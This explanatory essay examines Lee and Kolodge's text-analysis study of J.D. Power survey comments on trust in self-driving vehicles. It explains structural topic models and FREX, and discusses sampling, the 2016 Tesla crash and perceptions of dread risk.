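# Lee and Kolodge's Text-Analysis Study of Public Trust in Self-Driving Vehicles

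## The survey and the idea of trust behind the study

John D. Lee, an engineer at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who studies how people use automation, and Kristin Kolodge of the market research company J.D. Power wanted to learn why American drivers said they would or would not trust a self-driving vehicle. In surveys in 2016 and 2017, J.D. Power had asked about 16,000 drivers to rate their trust and to comment in their own words. Lee and Kolodge sorted the comments into 13 topics with a structural topic model, a statistical method for finding words that tend to occur together. Drivers who wrote about long testing tended to give favorable ratings, while those who wrote about hacking and glitches tended to give unfavorable ones. Comments about self-driving accidents and about trusting the technology once it matures were more prominent in 2017 than in 2016.

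Lee and Kolodge's article, *Exploring Trust in Self-Driving Vehicles Through Text Analysis*, appeared online in September 2019 and in the March 2020 issue of the journal *Human Factors*. In 2018, they had published a short conference paper on the same surveys. The following account of the article is based on its abstract and the slides from Lee's 2019 talk, *Trust, Control, and Communication in the Transport Network*.

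### Trust and appropriate trust

The study draws on an older idea of trust from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review article by Lee and See. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a person or a machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The definition includes vulnerability because trust only matters to someone who stands to lose something, as a passenger in a driverless car does.

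Lee and See defined trust as an attitude. Other researchers had defined it as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or as the state of being vulnerable, which Lee and See thought risked confusing trust with the other things that affect behavior. They drew on a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior when circumstances allow. Reliance is a behavior in this model, so a driver can trust an automated system and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it is more effort than it is worth. J.D. Power's trust ratings are therefore evidence of how people felt about self-driving vehicles, and only indirect evidence of whether they would buy one or get into one.

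People tend to rely on automation they trust. Lee and See want that trust to be appropriate, meaning that it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability and leads people to rely on it in situations it cannot handle. Undertrust, which Lee and See called "distrust" in 2004, falls short of the system's capability, so people turn down help that would have benefited them.

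Lee's driving example of overtrust is a fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, on May 7, 2016. A Model S struck a truck that was turning left across its path and passed underneath the trailer. The Tesla's driver, who died, had been using the car's automated cruise control and lane keeping. In *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated, attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield combined with the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It also faulted the design of the automation, which let the driver disengage from driving for long stretches, so overtrust can come partly from a product's design.

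Lee's example of undertrust is people in driverless cars who pressed the brake when there was no sign, even though the car was doing the driving.

Both labels depend on knowing what the car can do, so they are hard to apply to a survey about a vehicle that nobody could buy. In *Study*, a Cars.com article on the 2016 survey, Newman wrote that self-driving cars were years away. A respondent who said in 2016 that they definitely would not trust one may have judged the prototypes of the day quite accurately. Lower ratings in 2017 therefore do not prove that undertrust was growing, and could even mean that some people's trust had become more appropriate.

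Lee and See also describe three dimensions of trust. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably and predictably it achieves the person's goals, such as whether the car stops at every red light. Process is how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation, such as a snow-covered road. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether people believe the designers' intentions are good for them. People reason from one dimension to another. Someone who has watched a car brake smoothly for months may conclude that its software is sound, and someone who thinks the maker only wants money may doubt the software without ever seeing it fail. Lee and See consider trust fragile when it rests on a single dimension, and sturdier when it is based on an understanding of motives than when it is based only on a good record.

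Most of the drivers J.D. Power surveyed had probably never ridden in a self-driving car, so they could not judge one by its performance. According to Lee and See, people in that position base their initial trust on past experience in situations that seem similar, and on reputation and gossip.

### J.D. Power's two surveys

The ratings and comments come from the U.S. Tech Choice Study, an online survey in which J.D. Power asks consumers which vehicle technologies they want and what they would pay for them. Trust in automation was one item in a questionnaire that also covered technologies such as smart headlights and digital keys. The survey had 7,947 respondents in February and March 2016, and 8,517 in January and February 2017. Kolodge directed J.D. Power's research on driver interaction and presented the 2017 results to the press.

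The trust question began, "How much would you trust the ability of a vehicle equipped with self-driving ..." Respondents picked from an ordered set of options, which Lee calls a Likert scale. J.D. Power's published results include "definitely would", "probably would", "probably would not" and "definitely would not". Respondents could then add an open-ended comment to their rating. George and Niu (2017) report in *China Consumers Raise Their Hand High for Autonomous Vehicles*, a column for J.D. Power, that 31% of Americans chose one of the two favorable options, compared with 78% of Chinese respondents to the same questions.

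The question is about "ability", so it leans toward performance, one of Lee and See's dimensions of trust. The rating has no separate place for worries about how the software makes decisions or about the motives of the companies that sell it, so respondents could explain these only in the comments.

It also treats self-driving as a single thing, whereas people may trust one function and distrust another, which Lee and See call functional specificity. The 2017 respondents did make such distinctions. JD Power reported in its press release on that survey, *Hands Off?* (2017), that six of the ten features that most interested consumers before they saw a price were for collision protection or driving assistance. About 31% would pay $700 for emergency braking that could also steer. Kolodge told WardsAuto that the contrast reflected how big a step it is from a car that brakes and steers in an emergency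 to one that "does everything for you".

### Who answered

Lee and Kolodge call the sample nationally representative in their abstract. J.D. Power describes the 2017 respondents more narrowly, as consumers who had bought or leased a new vehicle in the past five years, and Newman describes the 2016 respondents the same way. Both descriptions can be true if the sample represented new-vehicle buyers across the country, but "nationally representative" then refers to those buyers and not to drivers in general.

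The survey left out people who buy only used cars, have kept the same car for more than five years, or have no car. It also left out most people who cannot drive, although Kolodge counted their freedom to get around among the main benefits of the technology. Lee argues in his slides for considering the trust of "incidental users", people such as pedestrians who have to deal with automated cars without having chosen one, but the survey reached them only if they were also new-vehicle buyers. These buyers had presumably come across more driver-assistance features than other drivers, which might have raised or lowered their trust, depending on how well the features worked.

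J.D. Power has since been more explicit on this point, stating in *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) that it balanced the results of a survey of 2,898 vehicle owners to match basic census demographics.

The 2016 and 2017 percentages are therefore not shares of all Americans, or even of all American drivers. The comparison between the years is more reliable, because J.D. Power recruited by the same rule both times. If the samples were random, which an online panel is not, chance would usually move an overall percentage by only about a point with around 8,000 respondents a year. Lee calls the data an "online panel survey", which normally means that respondents came from a standing pool of volunteers and does not imply that the same people answered twice. A difference between the years is safest to read as a difference between two groups of buyers.

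### What the ratings showed

One of Lee's slides is titled "Responses Are Less Favorable in 2017: Why?" J.D. Power's figures by generation are more detailed. The 2016 columns below come from Newman, and the 2017 levels from press coverage of the second survey.

| Generation (birth years) | Would trust, 2016 | Definitely would not, 2016 | Definitely would not, 2017 | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
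| Gen Z (1995–2004) | 55% | 11% | 22% | +11 |
| Gen Y (1977–1994) | 56% | 18% | 17% | −1 |
| Gen X (1965–1976) | 41% | 27% | 34% | +7 |
| Boomers (1946–1964) | 23% | 39% | 44% | +5 |
| Pre-Boomers (before 1946) | 18% | 40% | 49% | +9 |

According to the company's press release, "11% more" Gen Z consumers and "9% more" Pre-Boomers said they definitely would not trust the technology. Kolodge meant percentage points. AmericaJR's *Smart headlights, rear-view camera mirrors top J.D. Power Tech Choice Study* (2017) quotes her giving the increases as 11 percentage points for Gen Z and 5 points for Boomers, which match the levels in the table. The share of Gen Z who gave this answer therefore doubled from 11%, whereas a relative increase of 11% would have added only about one percentage point.

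It's less clear that Gen Z's trust fell overall. According to The Truth About Cars' *Study* (2017), another 23% of Gen Z said in 2017 that they probably would not trust the technology, which brings the two unfavorable answers to 45%. In 2016, 55% of Gen Z would have trusted it, which also leaves 45% who would not, if the survey offered only those four answers. On these figures, the unfavorable share stayed at 45%, but the strength of feeling within it changed. Kolodge noticed something similar, telling reporters that people who had been in the "probably" category a year earlier were now "more decisive", though this assumes that the two groups of respondents are comparable, since she was probably not following the same individuals. For Boomers, the same arithmetic gives a modest rise in the unfavorable share, from 77% to 81%.

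The Gen Z figures need some extra caution because they come from an unusual set of young people. By J.D. Power's definition, the generation was aged roughly 12 to 22 in early 2017, and the survey covered only those who had already bought or leased a new vehicle.

Other surveys from the period only partly agree. *Consumer Comfort with Vehicle Automation*, by Chaiwoo Lee, Seppelt and colleagues at MIT's AgeLab, also reports a drop between 2016 and 2017 in the share of people comfortable with full self-driving, followed by a slight rise in 2018. The motoring organization AAA found that the share of U.S. drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car stayed at three-quarters in 2016 and 2017, according to Augusta Free Press' *American drivers conflicted about self-driving cars*. A year later, the share who were afraid was falling, according to Korosec's *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don't Trust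 Self-Driving Cars* (2018). Fear of riding, comfort and trust in a vehicle's ability are different things, so these results don't contradict one another, but they are a reason not to read too much into a single year's change in any of the three.

Kolodge expected the distrust to correct itself as more buyers got used to features like adaptive cruise control, but so far it has not. In *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026) found that comfort with robotaxis and with privately owned self-driving cars declined over those years. In its 2026 survey, JD Power found that fewer than one in four consumers were comfortable riding in a fully self-driving vehicle.

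### Why the ratings could not explain the fall

When Kolodge presented the results, she attributed much of the decline to a growing awareness that "This is really coming", according to WardsAuto. The Williston crash was another obvious possible cause, since it happened between the 2016 and 2017 surveys. Kolodge said several consumers had mentioned the crash in their comments, "but I don't think that was it".

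That may be right, but nothing in the ratings favors it over the crash as an explanation. Both would put more people at the unfavorable end of the scale in 2017. Splitting the ratings by generation helps a little, since a good explanation should also account for Gen Y's ratings moving the other way, but it's easy to invent a reason for that afterwards. Two people can also answer "definitely would not" for unrelated reasons, one because they expect hackers and the other because they enjoy driving.

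J.D. Power could have given respondents a list of reasons to tick. Its surveys did cover some specific worries, and reports of both the 2016 and 2017 results mentioned privacy and hacking. But a worry present in both years doesn't explain a change between them unless it became more common or began to matter more to people, and a list includes only the reasons its designers thought of. In the comments, respondents could give any reason. Each comment also came with a rating and a year, so Lee and Kolodge could check which reasons went with distrust and which had become more common by 2017, provided they found a consistent way to sort thousands of short, untidy answers.

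## How a structural topic model finds themes in survey comments

To analyze open-ended survey answers, researchers have usually written a list of categories and had people assign each answer to one or more of them. A topic model doesn't need this list because it forms topics from words that tend to occur in the same comments. The structural topic model that Lee and Kolodge used also uses recorded facts about each comment or its writer, such as the survey year or the trust rating. *Structural Topic Models for Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Roberts, Stewart and colleagues, 2014) presented the method to survey researchers as a cheaper alternative to hand coding.

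### From comments to word counts

The first step is to clean the text. Roberts, Stewart and Tingley describe the usual routine in *stm*, their guide to the software. The software cuts words to their stems, so "hacking" and "hacked" both become "hack". It drops punctuation and stop words, common words such as "the" and "at" that carry little meaning on their own. It can also drop words that occur in very few comments, which removes any comment that contains only rare words. The keywords on Lee's slides are whole words like "worried" and "functions", so Lee and Kolodge either skipped stemming or restored the endings afterwards.

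The software then counts how often each remaining word appears in each comment. It ignores word order, so "I trust the car, not the driver" and "I trust the driver, not the car" produce identical counts. This is a handicap when analyzing comments about trust. Lee's slides give two typical comments for a topic named "Trust when mature". One reads "I do not trust this type technology at this point of development". The other begins "I trust the technology will be advanced to the point" and goes on to say that it will be safe once it is on sale. The writers lean toward opposite views, but both use "trust", "technology" and "point". A topic therefore indicates what a comment is about better than whether its writer is for or against self-driving vehicles, which is one reason to use the ratings as well.

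### The model

A topic model treats each comment as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a set of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. In a topic about hacking, "hackers" would have a high probability and "scenery" a tiny one. The model assumes that comments are generated from these mixtures and probabilities. People don't actually write this way, but the assumption makes it possible to work backwards from the words to the topics most likely to have produced them.

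Roberts, Stewart and Airoldi (2016), in *A Model of Text for Experimentation in the Social Sciences*, give the full recipe. In a version where covariates affect only the topic shares, it is:

$$\eta_d \sim \mathrm{Normal}(\gamma^\top x_d,\ \Sigma), \qquad \theta_{d,k} = \frac{\exp(\eta_{d,k})}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(\eta_{d,j})}$$

$$z_{d,n} \sim \mathrm{Multinomial}(\theta_d), \qquad w_{d,n} \sim \mathrm{Multinomial}(\beta_{z_{d,n}})$$

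$$\beta_{k,v} \propto \exp(m_v + \kappa_{k,v})$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $d$ is a comment, $n$ is a word position in it, $v$ is a word in the vocabulary, and $k$ is one of $K$ topics ($j$ also runs over the topics).
- $x_d$ is the list of covariates for comment $d$, for example a constant, the survey year and the rating.
- $\gamma$ is a table of coefficients with one row per covariate and $K-1$ columns. The last topic serves as the reference, with $\eta_{d,K}$ fixed at zero.
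- $\Sigma$ records how much the topic scores vary around their expected values, and which topics tend to rise and fall together.
- $\eta_d$ is the comment's list of raw topic scores, and $\theta_d$ is the same list turned into shares that add up to one.
- $z_{d,n}$ is the topic behind the word at position $n$, and $w_{d,n}$ is the word itself.
- $\beta_k$ is topic $k$'s list of word probabilities. It starts from $m_v$, the log of the word's overall frequency, and $\kappa_{k,v}$ raises or lowers that for the topic.

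For each word position, the recipe picks a topic according to the comment's shares, then picks a word according to that topic's probabilities.

The term $\gamma^\top x_d$ makes the model structural by letting a comment's expected topic shares depend on the covariates. For example, the expected share of a hacking topic can be higher in comments from people who gave low ratings. In latent Dirichlet allocation, the best-known ordinary topic model, every comment's shares come from the same distribution, regardless of who wrote it or when. A structural topic model can also let the words used within a topic vary with the covariates, by adding terms to $m_v + \kappa_{k,v}$. Lee and Kolodge's reported results concern the topic shares.

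Only the words and the covariates are known, so the software estimates the rest by alternating between two steps. It holds the topics fixed and finds the most likely shares for each comment, then holds the shares fixed and updates the word probabilities, $\gamma$, and $\Sigma$. It stops when another round barely improves the fit. The update of $\gamma$ is a linear regression with a penalty that pulls coefficients toward zero unless the data clearly support them.

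### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a model's three topics are hacking, testing and the enjoyment of driving. A driver writes, "Not until it's proven over years of testing. Hackers, viruses, glitches, a computer crash! And I enjoy driving." Cleaning the comment leaves ten words. If five come from the hacking topic, three from testing and two from enjoyment, its topic shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

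A word can belong to several topics, so the model calculates the probability that it came from each one. Suppose "crash" has a probability of 0.02 in the hacking topic, 0.005 in testing and 0.0025 in enjoyment, and it appears in a comment that is 50% hacking, 30% testing and 20% enjoyment. Multiplying each probability by the comment's share for that topic gives 0.01, 0.0015 and 0.0005, which add up to 0.012. The chance that "crash" came from the hacking topic is 0.01 divided by 0.012, or about 83%.

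To compare groups, the analyst averages the shares over all the comments in each one:

| Invented data | Hacking | Testing | Enjoyment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The comment above | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average for low raters | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Average for high raters | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Low raters devote an average of 30% of their words to hacking, three times the share among high raters. The average would be 30% if every low rater gave hacking three words in ten, or if three in ten wrote about nothing else, so it doesn't show how many mentioned it. The shares are estimates, so the software draws many plausible sets of them, repeats the comparison on each, and reports a range that includes this extra uncertainty.

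### Unsupervised or semi-supervised?

In the slides, Lee describes structural topic modeling as a move from an unsupervised to a "semi-supervised learning technique". A supervised method learns from examples that people have labeled, and a semi-supervised one usually combines a few labeled examples with many unlabeled ones. In the 2014 article, Roberts and colleagues call their model unsupervised because it infers the topics. They call the whole procedure, in which a researcher chooses the settings and interprets the results, "semiautomated".

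The earlier paper *The Structural Topic Model and Applied Social Science* (Roberts, Stewart and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes the structural topic model from supervised topic models, which are meant to predict a covariate, and from partially labeled ones, in which the user specifies that certain texts are at least partly about certain topics. A trust rating describes a driver's attitude but doesn't show whether the comment is about hacking or testing, so "unsupervised" is the better word. Lee's phrase does reflect that year and rating help shape the topics, which they don't do in an ordinary topic model.

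### Finding good label words

The output of the model is a set of numbered topics, each with a long list of word probabilities. Listing the most probable words is a poor way to find out what a topic is about, because words like "car" are common in every topic. FREX, short for frequency and exclusivity, looks for words that are both common in a topic and rare elsewhere:

$$\mathrm{FREX}_{k,v} = \left( \frac{\omega}{\mathrm{ECDF}\left(\beta_{k,v}/\sum_{j=1}^{K}\beta_{j,v}\right)} + \frac{1-\omega}{\mathrm{ECDF}(\beta_{k,v})} \right)^{-1}$$

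The fraction $\beta_{k,v}/\sum_j\beta_{j,v}$ is the word's exclusivity, its probability in topic $k$ divided by the sum of its probabilities in all topics. ECDF converts a score to a rank between 0 and 1, the proportion of words in the vocabulary with the same or a lower score. The weight $\omega$ sets how much exclusivity counts. Roberts and colleagues set it to 0.5 in their 2016 article, while the software guide uses 0.7, so the same topic can have slightly different keywords.

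The formula is a harmonic mean, which stays low if either rank is low. With invented ranks for a hacking topic and $\omega = 0.5$:

| Word | Frequency rank | Exclusivity rank | Ordinary average | FREX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| car | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| firewall | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| hackers | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

"Car" is common everywhere and "firewall" hardly ever comes up, so neither would help a reader much.

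Bischof and Airoldi (2012), in *Summarizing topical content with word frequency and exclusivity*, introduced the FREX score and tried it on news stories that Reuters staff had already sorted by subject. The most frequent words in the Environment category included "said", "would" and "year", while the top FREX terms included the stems of "Greenpeace", "pollution" and "waste". Because people had named the category beforehand, this is fair evidence that FREX identifies a subject better than word frequency does.

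### What the analyst decides

The analyst must choose the number of topics before fitting the model. Roberts and colleagues wrote in 2014 that no number is right in itself, since more topics just give a more detailed view. They used three for answers about immigration and 60 for answers about the most important problem facing the United States. Lee and Kolodge used 13.

Some measurements can narrow the choice of how many topics to use. Semantic coherence is high when a topic's most probable words often occur in the same comments. A model can score well on it with a few topics full of very common words, so analysts also look at exclusivity, which is high when a topic's top words are rare in other topics. In *Rules Versus Risk*, a Canadian study of how people see encounters between pedestrians and self-driving cars, Bardutz, Bigazzi and colleagues (2023) fitted models with 2 to 15 topics. They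 used the measurements to narrow the choice to 8 or 10, then chose 10 after reading the comments because two topics in the 8-topic model had no clear theme.

To name a topic, the analyst reads its FREX words and its exemplars, the comments in which the topic has the largest share, and writes a label that fits both. One topic on Lee's slides has the keywords "feel", "operation", "functions", "actions" and "risky". Its label, "Feel uncomfortable", makes more sense next to the exemplar comment, whose writer says "I just don't feel comfortable". A label that fits the exemplars may fit much less well for a comment in which the topic has a 20% share.

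### Objections and checks

Survey comments are often very short. One on Lee's slides has nine words, and cleaning would probably leave about half of them. So few words make the estimate for any one comment rough, although averages over thousands of comments are steadier. The model recovered known effects in simulations by Roberts and colleagues, but the simulated texts averaged about 40 words in one test and 167 in another, so the results offer limited reassurance about shorter comments.

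A comparison with human coders is more relevant. After the 2008 election, interviewers for the American National Election Study asked 2,323 people to name the country's most important problem, and coders sorted the answers into 69 categories. Roberts and colleagues fitted a 60-topic model to the same answers. Coders had put under terrorism all but three of the answers that the model rated as more than 20% about the topic "terror". The topic missed a fifth of the answers that coders had put there, mostly because they used the word "terrorist", which the model had put in a separate topic. No topic matched the one answer that coders had filed under "China". The method seems good at finding common themes, but a model with 13 topics could easily miss a worry that few drivers shared.

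The split between "terror" and "terrorist" also shows why the number of topics matters. A rise in comments about self-driving accidents might look smaller in a model that merged them with general worries about safety. Researchers usually check for this by refitting the model with somewhat more and fewer topics to see whether the finding holds. Results can also depend on the starting values. Roberts and colleagues ran their immigration model from 50 starting points and found that the ten models they kept were very similar. Their software now offers a fixed starting point, calculated from how often words occur together, which makes the result repeatable but doesn't determine how many topics to use.

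Someone else might have named the topics differently. *Text mining in survey data*, an article in *Survey Practice*, points out that human coding has the same weakness, since even trained coders are not fully consistent. Lee's slides include keywords and exemplar comments for several topics, which at least lets readers judge those names for themselves.

The most relevant objection to Lee and Kolodge's study is that it uses the ratings twice, first to help estimate the topics and then to report how the topics vary with the ratings. The invented numbers above show how this could matter. If a comment consists only of the word "crash", and we start from the average topic shares for the writer's group, the chance that the word came from the hacking topic is about 72% for a low rater and about 35% for a high rater. The same word counts more toward hacking when the writer's group has a higher average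 share of that topic.

The online appendix to *Structural Topic Models for Open-Ended Survey Responses* calls this concern reasonable and gives several replies. The penalty on $\gamma$ keeps weak relationships near zero. In a permutation test, which shuffles a covariate at random among the texts and refits the model, the false relationships did not appear. The alternative, fitting a plain topic model first and comparing groups afterwards, usually ignores the uncertainty in the shares and tended to understate real relationships in simulations.

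These replies are good, but the permutation test used data from an immigration experiment, and the result may not apply to J.D. Power's comments. The feedback should be weakest for topics with a distinctive vocabulary, like hacking, and strongest for short comments made of ordinary words. In *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) argue that nearly all causal conclusions from text depend on a simplified representation of it, in this case the topics. One safeguard is to discover the topics in half of the comments and measure them in the other half.

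### Using language models instead

Newer methods use a language model to represent the meaning of a whole answer as a list of numbers, so they can treat "low pay" and "low wage" as meaning much the same. One of them, BERTopic, groups answers whose numbers are close together and finds characteristic words for each group. It puts each answer in one group or sets it aside as an outlier.

*A Comparative Evaluation of Structural Topic Models and BERTopic* (Jiang, Liu and Fisher, 2026) compares the two methods on 14,238 answers from American childcare and early education providers about their families' biggest challenges. About a third of the answers had five words or fewer. BERTopic's topics were more coherent and easier to interpret, while the structural topic model's were often broad and mixed. Adding the survey question to each answer before processing it helped most, because it gave the language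 model some context for replies of one or two words. Using a more detailed numerical representation did not help and lost more answers as outliers.

For Lee and Kolodge's purposes, the older structural topic model still has one advantage over BERTopic: it estimates how topics vary with year and rating as part of the model, whereas Jiang and colleagues describe BERTopic's group comparisons as mainly descriptive. Their study doesn't test using a language model to code each answer from a list of categories, as a person would. That could account for "not" and word order, but someone would have to write the list or check one the model generated, and compare a sample of its coding with human coding.

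### A study that randomized the vehicle

Better topics would still not show why people's trust differed. Nobody assigned J.D. Power's respondents to a year or a rating, and a driver's rating and comment both express the same attitude. If people who gave low ratings write more about hacking, fear of hackers may have lowered their trust, or they may have already distrusted the car and mentioned hacking because it was a familiar reason.

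Bardutz and colleagues used the same kind of model in an experiment. They showed people in British Columbia eight video clips of pedestrians crossing in front of cars. All the cars had human drivers, but they told each participant that four of the clips, chosen at random, showed self-driving vehicles. Participants could comment after each clip, and 1,783 comments remained after cleaning. Because the descriptions were assigned at random, differences between the comments can be attributed to the description rather than to how the cars behaved.

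The description changed the prevalence of eight of the ten topics. When people believed a car was self-driving, they wrote more about whether it came to a complete stop and about the pedestrian's duty to be careful. When they believed a person was driving, they wrote more about whether the driver waited for the pedestrian to clear the crossing. Bardutz and colleagues conclude that people hold self-driving cars to the rules and judge human drivers more by the risk they create. The differences were small. For example, the odds of the complete-stop topic were 4.6% higher for supposedly self-driving cars. Bardutz and colleagues say that shifts of a few percentage points are typical of such models, and cite Lee and Kolodge's study as an example.

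Only about half of the participants left comments, and slightly more of the comments were about cars described as self-driving. The description may therefore have affected who commented as well as what they wrote. The contrast between rules and risk also depends on how the researchers interpreted their ten topics, and random assignment does not test that interpretation.

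## What the comments said, and the bases of trust drawn from them

The article's abstract names four of the 13 topics that Lee and Kolodge found, and Lee's 2019 slides name three more. The slides also list FREX words for four of these seven topics.

| Topic | FREX words | Went with | In 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tested for a long time | – | High ratings | – |
| Hacking & glitches | – | Low ratings | – |
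| Self-driving accidents | – | – | More prominent |
| Trust when mature | trust, point, years, life, early | – | More prominent, apparently among low raters |
| Control until proven | proven, issues, given, worried, safe, control | – | – |
| Feel uncomfortable | feel, operation, functions, actions, risky | – | – |
| Technology improving | develop, interested, technology, fully, fail | – | – |

A dash means that neither the abstract nor the slides give a result. Lee gave the talk while *Human Factors* was still reviewing the article, so some labels and keywords may have changed before publication.

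The topics overlap more than their names suggest. A typical comment for "Control until proven" reads "not proven enough yet, would feel out of control". More testing would address the lack of proof but not the feeling of being out of control. The writer of the typical "Feel uncomfortable" comment "can't explain it" but likes "to be in charge of the car", so test results might not help there either. Despite its optimistic name, "Technology improving" has "fail" among its keywords, and the writer of its example insists that new technologies "MUST secure federal permission to function". All three commenters are wary, but that doesn't establish that the topics were associated with low ratings.

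People on both sides seem to see testing as a reason for trust, though they may disagree about whether the industry has done enough of it. Drivers who trusted the car wrote about long testing, while those whose comments fell under "Control until proven" thought there hadn't been enough. Hacking is a different worry, because years of safe driving are weak evidence about an attack that nobody has tried yet.

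The growth of "Trust when mature" is harder to interpret. Lee writes that "negative comments" about trusting mature technology increased, which suggests the growth came from people who gave low ratings. These people were withholding trust until the technology matured. If they account for much of the fall in 2017, part of that fall reflected a judgment about timing.

### Did the Tesla crash lower trust?

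Comments about self-driving accidents became more prominent after the Williston crash, but Kolodge doubted that the crash caused the lower ratings.

The growth of the topic doesn't prove Kolodge wrong. Topic prevalence measures what people write about, which may differ from what changed their minds. If enough drivers who already distrusted self-driving cars in 2016 cited the crash in 2017 but gave the same rating as before, the topic would grow without anyone's trust changing.

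The crash could also have lowered the trust of people who never mentioned it. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) explain in *Facts vs. Fears* that people tend to judge an event as likely if they can easily recall or imagine it, so a recent disaster can distort their sense of risk. Purchases of earthquake insurance, for example, rise sharply after a quake and then fall as memories fade.

News coverage makes it even harder to separate cause from effect. Slovic and colleagues describe a study that compared two newspapers' coverage of causes of death with people's estimates of how many deaths each one caused. The correlation was about 0.70, and rose to between 0.85 and 0.89 after the researchers controlled for the true death rates. Even so, Slovic and colleagues did not conclude that the papers had biased their readers, because editors may also print what readers already care about. Likewise,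 coverage of the Tesla crash may have frightened drivers, or drivers who were already afraid may have paid more attention to it.

The growth of "Trust when mature" could be due to the fatal crash or to Kolodge's own explanation, that people had realized the technology was on its way. A fatal crash suggests that the technology is immature, and an approaching launch gives people a reason to say "not yet". Surveys of the same people shortly before and after the crash might have separated the two explanations. There was only one survey before the crash and another most of a year later, so the crash's effect on trust remains unknown.

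### Three bases of trust

Lee and Kolodge conclude that the comments align with societal, relational and experiential bases of trust, meaning the sources from which trust comes. In Lee's diagram, these appear alongside purpose, process and performance, the three dimensions of trust from Lee and See's 2004 review. Lee pairs each dimension with a way for trust to go wrong. The examples here are invented:

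| Basis | Dimension | When it fails | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Societal | Purpose | Betrayal | A resident trusts robotaxis because the state licensed them, then learns that the company hid crash reports. |
| Relational | Process | Violation | A driver trusts a carmaker after 20 years as a customer, then finds that its software ignores a rule the dealer said it would follow. |
| Experiential | Performance | Disappointment | A passenger who has had 50 smooth rides sits through a long, pointless stop. |

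The rows are only approximate. For example, a news report about a crash is a societal source, but what people learn from it concerns performance. Lee says the dimensions "shift with the basis", so someone who has never ridden in self-driving cars may depend more on beliefs about why companies are building them.

The rest of the diagram concerns risk. Lee writes that "Sense of control, trust, and performance combine to influence perceived risk". Two passengers who trust a car equally could therefore perceive different risks if only one has a button that stops it. The outcome is presumably acceptance, or whether people are willing to have and use the vehicle.

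The comments support some parts of this model better than others. Control comes up directly in "Control until proven" and in the example for "Feel uncomfortable". The demand for federal permission is a fair example of a societal basis. Testing concerns performance, although most of these drivers could only have heard about it from others. None of the seven named topics is clearly about the makers' motives, so purpose has weaker support.

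The links between the parts come from theory. Lee and Kolodge's topic model estimates how topic prevalence varies with year and rating, but it can't show that a sense of control lowers perceived risk or that lower perceived risk leads to acceptance. Betrayal, violation and disappointment also come from theory, since few respondents could have been let down by a self-driving car.

Another J.D. Power survey, which asked people about a hypothetical crash, provides some evidence for betrayal. Kolodge (2018), in *Bridging the Automated Vehicle Gap*, reports that people were more emotional and more willing to sue when the car was more automated. One respondent expected to feel "MAD and HORRIFIED" and to draw as much public attention to the crash as possible, which is closer to betrayal than to disappointment. But the survey was about legal liability, so it invited people to think about blame.

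Nordhoff and Hagenzieker (2024) agree with Lee on one of the links. For *I will raise my hand and say ‘I over-trust Autopilot’*, they interviewed 103 people who used partially automated cars. In the model they propose, trust is a belief that comes before the feeling of safety, much as trust influences perceived risk in Lee's diagram. They recruited through social media and by referral, and the interviews couldn't establish whether trust or the feeling of safety came first. They call for experiments to work out the relationship.

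### Dread risk and "how safe is safe enough?"

A dread risk is one that people see as uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic, and fear more than the statistics warrant. Lee uses the idea to make sense of the driver who couldn't explain why they felt uncomfortable. It would also help explain why a good safety record might not be enough to earn trust, because the danger drivers accept every day comes while they are in control, and a self-driving car removes that control.

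Lee's slides define dread risks as "uncontrollable and unobservable," citing Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987). Slovic, however, places lack of control under dread risk, along with catastrophic potential and fatal consequences, and unobservability under a second factor called unknown risk. A self-driving car could score high on both factors, since passengers can neither steer it nor see the reasons for its actions.

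Lee also cites Slovic for the claim that people perceive dread risk as 1,000 times greater than controlled risk. Slovic's article does include the factor of 1,000, but as a comparison of voluntary and involuntary risks. It comes from the engineer Chauncey Starr, who estimated in 1969 that people accept risks from voluntary activities such as skiing about 1,000 times as great as those they would tolerate from involuntary hazards with the same benefits. Starr was estimating how much risk people accept, rather than how dangerous they think it is. Slovic adds that later studies found that control, familiarity and catastrophic potential also matter.

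Being 1,000 times safer than a human driver would be an unworkable safety standard. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the cities where it runs robotaxis are involved in 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A car 1,000 times safer would have had about one in the 271.3 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026. They had roughly 180, which is 82% fewer than the estimate for human drivers. At least 88 of those were front-to-rear collisions. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, so even a perfect driver would fail the standard after being hit from behind a few times.

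Starr's distinction between voluntary and involuntary risk is more useful than the number. People choose to get into a robotaxi, but pedestrians and other drivers don't choose to share the road with one. Of the applications in JD Power's 2026 survey, people were most comfortable with self-driving commercial vehicles carrying goods, which scored 46 out of 100. But only 16% were comfortable sharing the road with a fully self-driving semi-truck.

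The question "how safe is safe enough?" has at least two answers. If the aim is fewer injuries, a car somewhat safer than human drivers is an improvement, but people may demand much more before they accept one. Kolodge reports that many consumers think crashes with automated vehicles "should not occur". In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of an association of state highway safety offices complains that people have expected these vehicles to be "flawless" while accepting the human driving record.

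Refusing or putting off safer cars out of dread could increase deaths on the road. Lee cites the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who argued that this happened after the September 11 attacks, when some Americans drove instead of flying. But some demands for extra safety are reasonable, for instance because one software error, unlike one driver's drowsiness, could affect thousands of cars at once.

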